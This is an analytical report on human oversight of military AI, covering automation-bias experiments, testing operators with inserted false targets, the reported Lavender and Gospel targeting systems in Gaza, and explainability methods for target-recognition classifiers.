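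Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference when people could not check the advice. In their first experiment, 135 people completed 12 trials of a simulated drone campaign. In each trial they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to launch a missile.

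When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, little better than chance. Those who kept their answer had been more confident at first. The task was deliberately unlike real targeting, and the participants had no reason to know that the robot was guessing. Still, the contrast with the cadets suggests that people need an independent way to check a recommendation, as well as permission to refuse it.

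Researchers disagree about whether expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was weaker when experts did realistic tasks from their own field, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check the AI carefully.

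An experiment on radiologists suggests that expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The radiologists were doing their usual kind of work, without the danger of combat. But wrong suggestions were far more frequent than they would be in a good medical product, so the result measures how people respond to an error, not how often errors occur in practice.

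Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel who searched sonar images of the seabed for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. Software highlighted likely targets, with some false alarms and misses. As the personnel grew tired, their detection accuracy with the software held up, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Their task was closer to combat than a survey is, because they had trained for it as part of their jobs. But they faced no enemy and were searching for objects, not deciding whether to attack.

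### Which protections work?

None of these experiments tests **training on system failures** by itself. The cadets' results are consistent with such training helping, and both Patriot investigations found that crews had not learned to expect false alarms. The Defense Science Board, as Hawley quotes it, wanted training on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A reviewer can require such training and set a pass mark. In the two Aegis incidents, however, sailors who had learned that their equipment could fail still misread it under stress, which is a reason not to rely on training alone.

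Participants in all three targeting experiments **recorded a judgement before they saw the machine's answer**, yet many still deferred to the machine. Protection may be stronger if operators never see the answer while they work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers greatly improved their accuracy when the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear among people who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

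For an air-defence crew, this could mean that one operator reports whether a track is climbing or descending, and how fast, without seeing how the computer has classified it. The software would then compare the report with the classification and warn of any mismatch. Recording the first judgement would also let investigators see later how often operators changed their minds to match the computer's classification.

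**A second reviewer** helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of the machine's errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time:

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

If two reviewers look at the same screen and talk to each other, they could miss the same 20%. The F/A-18 incident was worse because each group's report made the others more confident. A condition should therefore require the second reviewer to decide before learning the first one's decision and, if possible, to use a different source, such as a camera instead of a radar track.

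Displayed uncertainty affects how people respond to a machine's advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so heeding this description could not have made the cadets more accurate. A display reading "80% likely to be a missile" is useful only if about 80% of such tracks are missiles. Engineers can check this against past tracks, as long as the mix of aircraft and missiles has not changed. Explanations may also change how much people rely on a machine, though not always for the better.

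The evidence for workload limits is indirect. In the sonar experiment, tired personnel kept finding targets but their confidence became less reliable, which a supervisor who watched only their accuracy would not have noticed. A limit on hours is sensible if commanders use operators' confidence to decide what to do next. A limit on the number of cases is easier to work out. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can do at most 12 an hour, and a log showing 60 approvals in an hour is evidence that the checks did not happen. The approval times reported in Gaza raise this problem.

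### Testing operators with false cases

All these protections are meant to make operators catch errors. Testing whether operators catch them requires knowing which of the machine's recommendations are wrong.

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve, and 100 of them are wrong. Operators who catch 80% of the errors let 20 through, while operators who accept every proposal let through all 100. An inspector cannot tell from the overall rejection rate how well operators are doing. Operators who reject 80 proposals may have caught 80 errors, but if they chose those 80 at random, they would be expected to catch only eight and let 92 through.

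A separate team can solve this by inserting nominations that it knows to be wrong, without telling the operators which they are. If the team inserts $n$ test cases and the operators reject $k$ of them, the estimated rejection rate is:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k}{n}$$

With 80 rejections out of 100, the estimate is 80%, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is:

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.08$$

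The true rate is therefore probably between 72% and 88%, so 12 to 28 of the 100 real errors would pass. With 20 test cases, the margin grows to about 18 percentage points, so 2 to 38 errors could pass.

A reviewer who wants 95% confidence that operators reject at least 80% of errors needs a stricter pass mark than 80%. The pass mark is the smallest $k$ that a team with a true rate of 80% would reach by luck no more than 5% of the time:

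$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.8^{i}\, 0.2^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

| Inserted cases | Rejections needed to pass | Chance that a team with a true rate of 90% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |
| 200 | 170 | 99% |

Fourteen cases are enough in principle, but most good teams would fail. One hundred is a reasonable compromise. The reviewer could then write:

The test team inserts one wrong nomination for every 50 real ones without telling the operators. Together, the operators must reject at least 87 of every 100 wrong nominations inserted, and each operator must reject at least seven of every ten. If they fail, the unit stops using machine nominations until its operators have retrained and passed a new test series.

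The minimum for each operator is necessary because a good team result can hide a careless member. If nine operators reject 87 of their 90 cases and the tenth accepts all ten, the team still passes. Even a team with a true rejection rate of 90% will fail about one series in eight, so a failure should lead to retraining before anyone considers punishment.

At one test case per 50 nominations, a series of 100 test cases takes 5,000 nominations. A headquarters that handles 1,000 nominations a week would finish in five weeks, but a small unit that handles 20 a week would need almost five years. The small unit would have to run most of its tests in a simulator, where operators know that nothing is at stake.

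The inserted errors must also resemble the system's real ones. If the test team uses obvious mistakes, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, operators may score 95% and still fail to notice when the system misidentifies a lorry as a missile launcher. The best source is errors that investigators have already confirmed, with the location and other details changed. Test teams can also create realistic artificial cases, as Smith and colleagues did by placing synthetic targets in sonar data from real practice missions. The software must remove each inserted case as soon as the operator has decided, before anyone can send it to a weapon. Engineers should test this removal before the test team inserts any false nominations.

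### Burden, altered behaviour and rejected good advice

Inserting one fake target for every 50 real nominations gives operators 2% more work, which they may object to. If each check takes five minutes, 1,000 real nominations take 83 hours and the 20 fake ones add 100 minutes. That is acceptable for staff who select targets over days. Inserting fake missiles would be reckless for a Patriot crew under attack, because one could distract them from a real missile during the minute they have to respond. Air-defence crews should face fake targets in simulators and exercises instead.

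The tests will also change how operators behave, and to some extent they should, because people who expect a false case check every case more carefully. The measured rate is then valid only while the tests continue, so the condition must require them for as long as the unit uses the system. A more serious problem would arise if operators learned to recognise the inserted cases, perhaps because they always arrived on Monday mornings or lacked a video clip. Operators' scores would then improve while they continued to miss real errors. The test team can check for this by asking operators afterwards to guess which cases were inserted.

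Too many false cases could also make operators distrust a good system. Smith and colleagues describe earlier research in which people responded less well to automated alerts when false alarms were common. If 1% of a system's nominations are wrong, adding one false case for every 50 real ones nearly triples the share of errors that operators see. The test team should therefore reveal each inserted case after the decision, so that operators do not mistake it for a system error. However, a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An occasional false case may therefore be most useful when the system rarely makes mistakes.

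Operators may also learn to reject too much. An operator who rejects every nomination catches all 100 inserted errors but makes the system useless. If operators reject 20% of the 900 correct nominations in the example, they lose 180 of them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how people use AI at work, argues that such tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

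The West Point experiment is probably weaker evidence of this danger than it seems. It reports "algorithm aversion", or rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials, but that figure probably includes many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept the answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching.

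The test team can measure how often operators reject sound advice by also inserting nominations that it knows to be correct. If operators accept at least 87 of 100, the reviewer can be 95% confident that they accept at least 80% of sound advice. How high to set this second pass mark depends on the weapon. A headquarters that wrongly rejects a bridge as a target can reconsider it the next day, but a Patriot crew that wrongly rejects a missile warning may have no second chance to protect the people below.

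## Israel's Lavender and Gospel: human approval of machine-nominated targets

Lavender nominates people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other structures. In Gaza, the two systems could propose targets faster than Israeli intelligence officers could examine them. Both are decision-support systems, since people decide whether to attack, so they are a test of the condition that a human must approve each target.

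### From nomination to attack

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. The organisation thinks developers gave the software data on people the military already suspected, and that it searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar "target machine". Sharing a chat group with a suspect could raise a person's score. So could repeatedly changing phones or addresses, and many civilians displaced by the war do both.

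Less is known about Gospel than about Lavender, though Human Rights Watch thinks the two probably work in a similar way. Gospel can produce up to 100 targets a day, according to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025), whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year.

Analysts examine each system's nominations and send recommendations to senior intelligence officers, who choose the targets. Other staff then decide when, where and with what weapon to attack. When the target is a person, the military often also uses a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when the target enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home.

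The condition "a human must approve each target" does not specify whether the human must approve the person, the strike, or both. An officer might correctly approve a man as a target on Monday, but by Thursday his brother might be carrying the phone used to locate him. A reviewer should therefore require one approval for the person and another for each strike.

### Two accounts of the checks

Most public evidence about the checks on Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence, according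 to an extract in Longreads (2024). One source said that people were often only a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each name to check that the target was a man. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources' claims, reported them as saying that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

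A February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI is evidence against one of the IDF's denials. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The presentation does not establish how carefully anyone checked the results in late 2023.

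Both accounts of the checks could be partly true, because the IDF describes its rules while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. They clearly conflict only if the rules were already in force in the first weeks of the war. The IDF's June 2024 statement does not give the date of the rules or the time analysts spent on each target. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out, outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

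Küsters and Conradie (2026) conclude in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that Israel and the United States both formally require human approval but undermine it through the volume and speed of targeting and the incentives on staff. Their evidence on Gaza comes largely from earlier reporting, so the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate remain the claims of anonymous sources. These claims are still specific enough to use in testing a condition on legal reviews.

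### Does the duty to review cover this software?

Buchan argues that software counts as a means of warfare if it processes information for targeting. On this view, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? all need a review under Article 36, even though the software itself injures nobody and people decide whom to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate does not need one.

Lavender meets this definition even if it is a database, because a database that helps analysts find targets processes information for targeting. The definition may be too broad, since it could also cover a shared spreadsheet of suspects.

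The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska offers a way to narrow it. *Article 36* (2022), Klonowska's book chapter on decision-support systems, would require a review if an item meets four criteria: it makes IHL harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. In a blog post, Klonowska (2022) also distinguishes a camera that only displays video from software that recognises targets and gives commanders information to act on. The spreadsheet is closer to the camera if it shows only what analysts typed into it. A system that scores people who were never entered as suspects is clearly closer to the target-recognition software.

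According to Buchan, Klonowska concludes that such systems are at least methods of warfare, a term that covers the general ways in which forces use their weapons and equipment. The argument therefore does not depend on calling the software a means of warfare. It also has a practical advantage, because a reviewer who treats Lavender as equipment might measure only its accuracy. Reviewing the method would also require asking how many names the system will produce, who will check them and how much time they will have.

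Buchan reports that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so targeting software needs a review only if it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan considers Israel's Iron Dome air defence a single weapon system because it detects a rocket, decides whether to intercept it and guides the interceptor without interruption. With Lavender, an analyst interrupts the process to approve the target. Under the American practice, that step could exempt the software from legal review, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Such an exemption would be misguided, because software needs more scrutiny when people barely check its output than when they check it thoroughly.

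Israel supports legal reviews in principle, but the IDF's statement on Lavender and Gospel does not mention a legal review of either tool. This gap has grown more important because, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits decision-support systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran.

### The arithmetic of approval

A reviewer could have approved Lavender on condition that a human approve each target. If Abraham's sources are right, officers could have met that condition for 37,000 people without examining the evidence against any of them.

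If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. This assumes that "90% accurate" means 90% of the people on the list were militants, which is how Jessica Dorsey, a Utrecht law professor quoted by Küsters and Conradie, understands it. If it meant that the software classified 90% of all residents correctly, nobody could calculate from it how many names were wrong. Confirming that each person was male would have removed only the women, so even if women made up half of the 3,700, about 1,850 men who were not militants would have remained.

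The total review time follows from the number of names and the time spent on each:

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 740{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours}$$

$$37{,}000 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 370{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 6{,}170 \text{ hours}$$

The same relation gives the largest number of targets that a team can review in a day. If $A$ analysts each work $h$ hours and spend $t$ hours on each target, that number is:

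$$N_{\max} = \frac{A \times h}{t}$$

The table applies this to an illustrative team of 20 analysts who each spend eight hours a day on reviews.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Most names per day | Days to finish the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 28,800 | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | 960 | 39 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 160 | 231 |

A condition on the quality of review therefore also limits how many targets can be approved. If a proper check takes an hour, these 20 analysts can approve at most 160 people a day, however many the software nominates. At the pace reported from Iran, 1,000 targets a day, hour-long checks would occupy 125 analysts, or 250 if a second person checked every target independently.

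Many real fighters may move or attack before an analyst reaches their names, but analysts can start with the most important targets. Abraham's sources said they spent only seconds on each name partly because most people on the list were so unimportant. Killing a low-ranking fighter also usually brings less military advantage, so the law permits less harm to the people around him.

Raising the minimum score for a nomination would also save time. Suppose that 5% of the 10,000 highest-scoring names are wrong, and 12% of the other 27,000. The whole list then contains 3,740 errors, close to the reported 10%, but only 500 of them are in the top group. Reviewing only that group would avoid most of the errors and leave 3.7 times as long for each name, but it would miss 23,760 actual militants with lower scores. A legal reviewer should fix the minimum score in the approval, because officers under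 pressure could otherwise lower it and quickly lengthen the list.

### A stricter condition

A reviewer could replace "a human must approve each target" with the following condition, in which the numbers are again illustrative:

*A trained analyst must be able to justify each target without the software's score, using at least one source that the software did not use. The screen must show the intelligence behind the nomination, the date of each item and any evidence that the person is a civilian. The analyst may refuse or postpone any nomination without a superior's permission, has no quota and reviews at most 30 nominations in an eight-hour shift. The analyst records the evidence and the reasons for every decision. An approval lapses after 48 hours, and a commander must assess each strike separately.*

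Independent evidence must come from a source that Lavender did not use to mark the target. If Lavender marks a man because his phone appears in a militant chat group, an analyst who finds the number in the chat log has confirmed only that the software read the log correctly. The man may have bought the phone second-hand the week before. A recent photograph of him carrying a rocket would be independent evidence if someone identified him without using the phone.

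The IDF's rule that neither tool may be the "sole basis" for a target is a useful start, but an official could argue that checking a person's sex adds a second basis. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, goes further and would stop AI systems from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. However, two analysts could disagree about which piece of evidence in the same file was primary. It is easier to remove the AI's score and ask whether the rest of the file still justifies the attack.

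The minimum information given to an analyst must include more than a confidence score. Klonowska (2026), in *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, a thesis based partly on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, warns that such a score does not correspond directly to the legal concept of doubt. IHL requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A score of 90 out of 100 may mean only that someone resembles known militants more closely than most people do, so an analyst needs the underlying facts to judge whether doubt remains. Evidence in the person's favour should be on the same screen, since analysts in a hurry are unlikely to search for it.

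Analysts need the authority and time to refuse nominations, because they can have a "reject" button and still be afraid to press it. One Israeli source told the Guardian that superiors shouted at staff to bring them more targets, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that analysts are likely to defer to the machine when they cannot check it. A cap of 30 nominations a shift leaves an average of 16 minutes for each. Unlike a fixed minimum time per nomination, a cap lets an analyst spend two minutes on an obvious mistake and an hour on a difficult case.

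An inspector can use an analyst's recorded reasons to see whether the analyst examined the evidence. If 200 files contain the same sentence, somebody probably pasted it in. The inspector can also pick 50 approvals at random, hide the scores and ask another analyst to decide each case again. These checks work only if nobody can rewrite the records after a strike.

### What if somebody has already checked?

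A defender of the Israeli procedure can reply that 20 seconds may be enough for a final approval, and that even a careful process would look reckless if judged by its last step alone. If one analyst has spent three hours on a file and a second has confirmed it, a senior officer needs only to see that both have signed. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF says its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and an Israeli official told the Washington Post that Gospel's nominations enter the "target bank" only after an analyst has vetted them.

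The reply is sound if those earlier checks concerned the same question. For example, an analyst might have established in 2022 that two men belonged to the same chat group without establishing that either was a fighter. If Lavender drew that conclusion later, the 20-second check was the first time a person considered it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) asks whether analysts vet targets after the machine's initial assessment and before the file reaches the people who handle the strike. The Guardian's sources said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser used to sign it off, but that pressure to work faster grew after 7 October.

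An inspector should therefore add up the human work done on each target after the software nominated it, and identify who checked each fact. The condition could allow a 20-second final approval if a named analyst had completed the full check within the previous 48 hours. Otherwise, the senior officer would have to complete the check or reject the target.

Even the total review time can only indicate a possible problem. Twenty seconds is too short to read a file, but an analyst may leave one open for an hour and spend little of that time reading it. A test team could measure whether analysts catch errors by inserting nominations it knows to be false, as in the tests described for other operators. Klonowska argues that commanders, too, should question whether it is reasonable to rely on a system in a particular situation. A commander who receives 300 approved names could start by asking how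 many the analysts rejected that day, and why.

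## Requiring explanations from a target-recognition system

An analyst with an hour and an intelligence file can check a nomination from Lavender without knowing how the software produced it, but a drone operator may have only a video picture, the software's label and a few seconds. Suppose the drone's image classifier, which labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian, labels a farmer's lorry loaded with irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. A reviewer who foresaw such mistakes could approve the drone on condition that the software explain its labels. But engineers can produce an explanation for almost any label, and some of these explanations have little to do with how the classifier works.

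### Who needs the explanation?

Before approval, the reviewer needs to know what the classifier generally relies on, which might be tracks and gun barrels or the muddy fields where the engineers photographed the tanks. The reviewer can spend weeks on this, with the engineers' help. The operator needs to know whether to doubt the label on a particular lorry, and may have five seconds to decide. If the drone attacks the lorry, an investigator needs to know what produced the wrong label, whether other drones have the same fault, and who could have foreseen it. The investigator can take months, but needs the original image and the exact version of the software.

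Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, likewise separate the needs of developers, commanders and investigators. They want developers to make a system interpretable from the start, while its weaknesses can still be corrected. They do not expect a commander to trace an algorithm when lives are at risk, but they want testers to tell commanders about any weaknesses they found. After a violation, the state has to find the cause and prevent it from happening again in any weapon that runs the same software.

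Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations help designers and troubleshooters far more than the people who use a weapon. If a drone is unsupervised, nobody can read its explanations during an attack. Engineers could list the likely explanations beforehand, but the list would be too long to use or too short to cover what the drone might encounter. The Swedish defence research agency FOI also found that the techniques then available were useful mainly for finding bugs during development, according to a report quoted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre.

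### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal detectors, which respond to patterns such as edges or wheels. It calculates how much the score for "military" would rise if each detector responded more strongly, then colours the places where the influential detectors respond.

For the farmer's lorry, the heat map might be red over the pipes. The operator would learn which part of the image the classifier used, but not whether it responded to the pipes' shape, their shine or the angle of the stack. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps explain the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but the two maps look very similar.

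Explanations that mark parts of an image can still expose a bad classifier. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 students of machine learning, and ten students trusted it. The researchers then added explanations, made by hiding patches of each picture to find the ones that affected the answer. These highlighted the snow, and only three students still trusted the classifier. Snow is easy to recognize as separate from the wolf, but a misleading texture in a radar image would be much harder to notice.

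Two years later, other researchers found that some heat maps barely depend on the trained model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, describes their "sanity checks", in which they replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones, destroying what it had learned. Many methods still produced much the same maps. Such a map might outline the lorry only because the lorry has sharp edges, and it would look convincing to an operator without explaining the label.

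Engineers can also test whether a heat map is faithful, meaning that the regions it colours really affected the label. In a deletion test, they hide the reddest patches first and record how quickly the classifier's score falls. *LAYER* (2025), a medical imaging study, summarises the result as the area under the curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0+s_n}{2}+s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{n-1}\right)$$

Here $s_0$ is the score for the full image, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores after each of the $n$ steps. Suppose the engineers hide four groups of patches in the order given by the map, and the score falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area is 0.30. If they hide the patches in random order and the score falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.55. The lower figure for the map shows that it found patches that mattered.

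The result depends heavily on how the engineers hide a patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans and hid patches in four ways. These are their deletion scores for Grad-CAM, one of the two best methods:

| How the researchers hid patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
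| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Removal from the network's calculations | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

If a reviewer required a difference of at least 0.15, the same method would fail two versions of the test and pass the other two. Black patches probably make a scan so unlike the training images that the classifier's confidence drops sharply whichever patches the researchers hide. Poolpol and colleagues prefer the last version, which leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently with a more accurate classifier.

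A good deletion score is not enough either. According to the 2025 survey, a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness. An enemy could also interfere, since earlier studies cited by Poolpol and colleagues found that changes too small to see can alter a heat map.

### Dividing the score among parts of the image

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the classifier's score. One way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied it to radar images of military vehicles. Their "players" were three regions of each image: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background. The share of region $i$ is:

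$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all regions, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The formula gives the amount each region adds to the score, averaged over every possible order of revealing the regions one at a time.

Suppose the score for "military" is 0 when everything is hidden and 100 for the full image. It is 30 with only the vehicle visible, 10 with only the shadow and 40 with only the background. It is 50 for vehicle and shadow, 80 for vehicle and background, and 50 for shadow and background. The six orders then give:

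| Order of revealing | Vehicle adds | Shadow adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, background | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Vehicle, background, shadow | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Shadow, vehicle, background | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Shadow, background, vehicle | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Background, vehicle, shadow | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Background, shadow, vehicle | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| **Average** | **40** | **15** | **45** |

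The background contributes more than the vehicle, which should worry a reviewer even if every label in the trials was correct.

Li and colleagues found this fault in real networks. They examined eight, which identified ten types of vehicle with 93% to 98% accuracy in tests. The background received 27% to 50% of the attribution. The most accurate network relied on the background most, and only 27% of its attribution went to the vehicle. The researchers who collected the images in the 1990s had recorded the different types against slightly different grassland, and the differences were the same in the training and test images. A network could therefore score well by recognising the grass. One network identified four types of vehicle better when the vehicle was hidden. Another radar study, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), found that accuracy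 fell as the background became more intense.

Li and colleagues replaced hidden regions with random noise unlike any of the three regions, and a different replacement could change the shares. The method also doesn't identify which property of the background mattered or give an error rate. It becomes laborious if engineers want more detail, since three regions have eight combinations to test but 20 have more than a million.

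### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different label, such as "If the pipes lay flat, the label would be civilian." Engineers decide which changes to allow, search for the smallest one that flips the label, and check that the altered scene could exist. Without this check, the smallest change may be a scattering of altered pixels that no person can see. A realistic counterfactual helps the operator decide what to look at, but it is incomplete because other changes might also have flipped the label.

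*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) applies a similar idea to heat maps, with questions such as "Why Car and not Truck?" The map marks the regions that distinguish the two, and researchers test it by removing those regions and measuring whether the classifier can still tell a car from a truck. The drone's operator would learn more from a map showing why the system chose "rocket launcher" over "lorry" than from one showing everything that made the vehicle look like a launcher.

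Engineers can instead build an interpretable model, in which a person can read the steps that produce the label. One part of the software might look for tracks, a turret, a gun barrel and launch rails, and a short rule might label a vehicle military if the software finds at least two of them. The rule is a faithful explanation of the label because it produces the label. But the software that finds launch rails is probably a neural network, and if it mistakes a stack of pipes for launch rails, nobody may know why. Kwik and Van Engers warn that a whole system can remain opaque even if people can interpret each of its models. They also point out that programmers turn to machine learning because it is hard to write rules for perception in complicated surroundings.

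Pruning, which removes less important parts of a network, is a partial alternative. *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports that pruning made heat maps more faithful for the kind of vision software used in vehicles, while networks trained in other ways produced noisier maps. A reviewer should therefore require a new faithfulness test after retraining, even if the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

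### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the operator. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who received AI predictions with explanations written by a language model. On average, the explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. People relied on the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as on correct ones. They also took longer to decide, and their response times varied more. These were written explanations, so the result may not apply to heat maps, but it is a reason to doubt that an explanation works just because operators accept more of the system's labels.

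*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, reports that earlier research on explanations had mixed results. Some experiments found that complicated explanations misled people, while another found that causal explanations helped them recognise when an AI was unreliable. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. They were more likely to question the AI if a visual explanation contradicted a written one. An operator might therefore benefit from two explanations produced by different methods, if there is time to compare them.

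*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depends on the task, so an explanation that helps people read medical scans may not help them identify lorries. Its first study revealed information in stages to separate the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation. A reviewer could do the same in a simulator, with operators recording a decision after seeing the picture alone, again after seeing the label, and again after seeing the explanation. If they rejected 80 of 100 wrong labels before the explanation and only 70 after it, the explanation would have made them worse at catching errors.

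Wood also warns that explanations may lead commanders to believe that anyone trained on one system can operate a similar one. A short explanation leaves out many subtle influences on a label, and operators learn to recognise these by working with a particular machine. The reviewer should therefore still require training on the exact system.

### Does the law require explainability?

No treaty requires a weapon's software to be explainable, but Kwik and Van Engers argue that using fully opaque AI could violate IHL because so many of its rules depend on foresight. For example, a commander who cannot foresee what the weapon will do cannot judge proportionality. Reviewers also struggle to establish that an opaque weapon is reliable, and after an unlawful attack the state may be unable to find the cause or the person responsible.

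The argument is most convincing about what happens after an attack. Kwik and Van Engers cite *US v. Coscia*, in which a trader used an algorithm to place false orders. The court's finding of intent relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with this function. If he had asked only for a program that maximised profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. A commander whose drone learned an unlawful way to find targets could have a similar defence.

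The argument is weaker on foresight, because people can predict things they cannot explain. Wood points out that soldiers can lawfully use a weapon if they know when it works and when it fails, even if they do not know why. The argument also covers only systems that nobody can interpret at all. Few systems would be that opaque, because engineers who can run a classifier on altered images can usually calculate at least rough attributions. A more likely case is a weapon whose foreign supplier refuses access to the software. A buyer could prevent this by making access for testing a term of the contract.

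The radar study supports Buchan's warning that good test results without a technical explanation may be luck. A network that scored 98% partly by recognising grass might do much worse in a desert, and its test results would not show this. But the warning is weaker when the tests are more varied. If the classifier still scores 98% in deserts, forests, car parks and snow, luck is an unlikely reason. An explanation does not make up for poor testing either, because a classifier shown to rely on gun barrels may still mistake irrigation pipes for them one time in ten.

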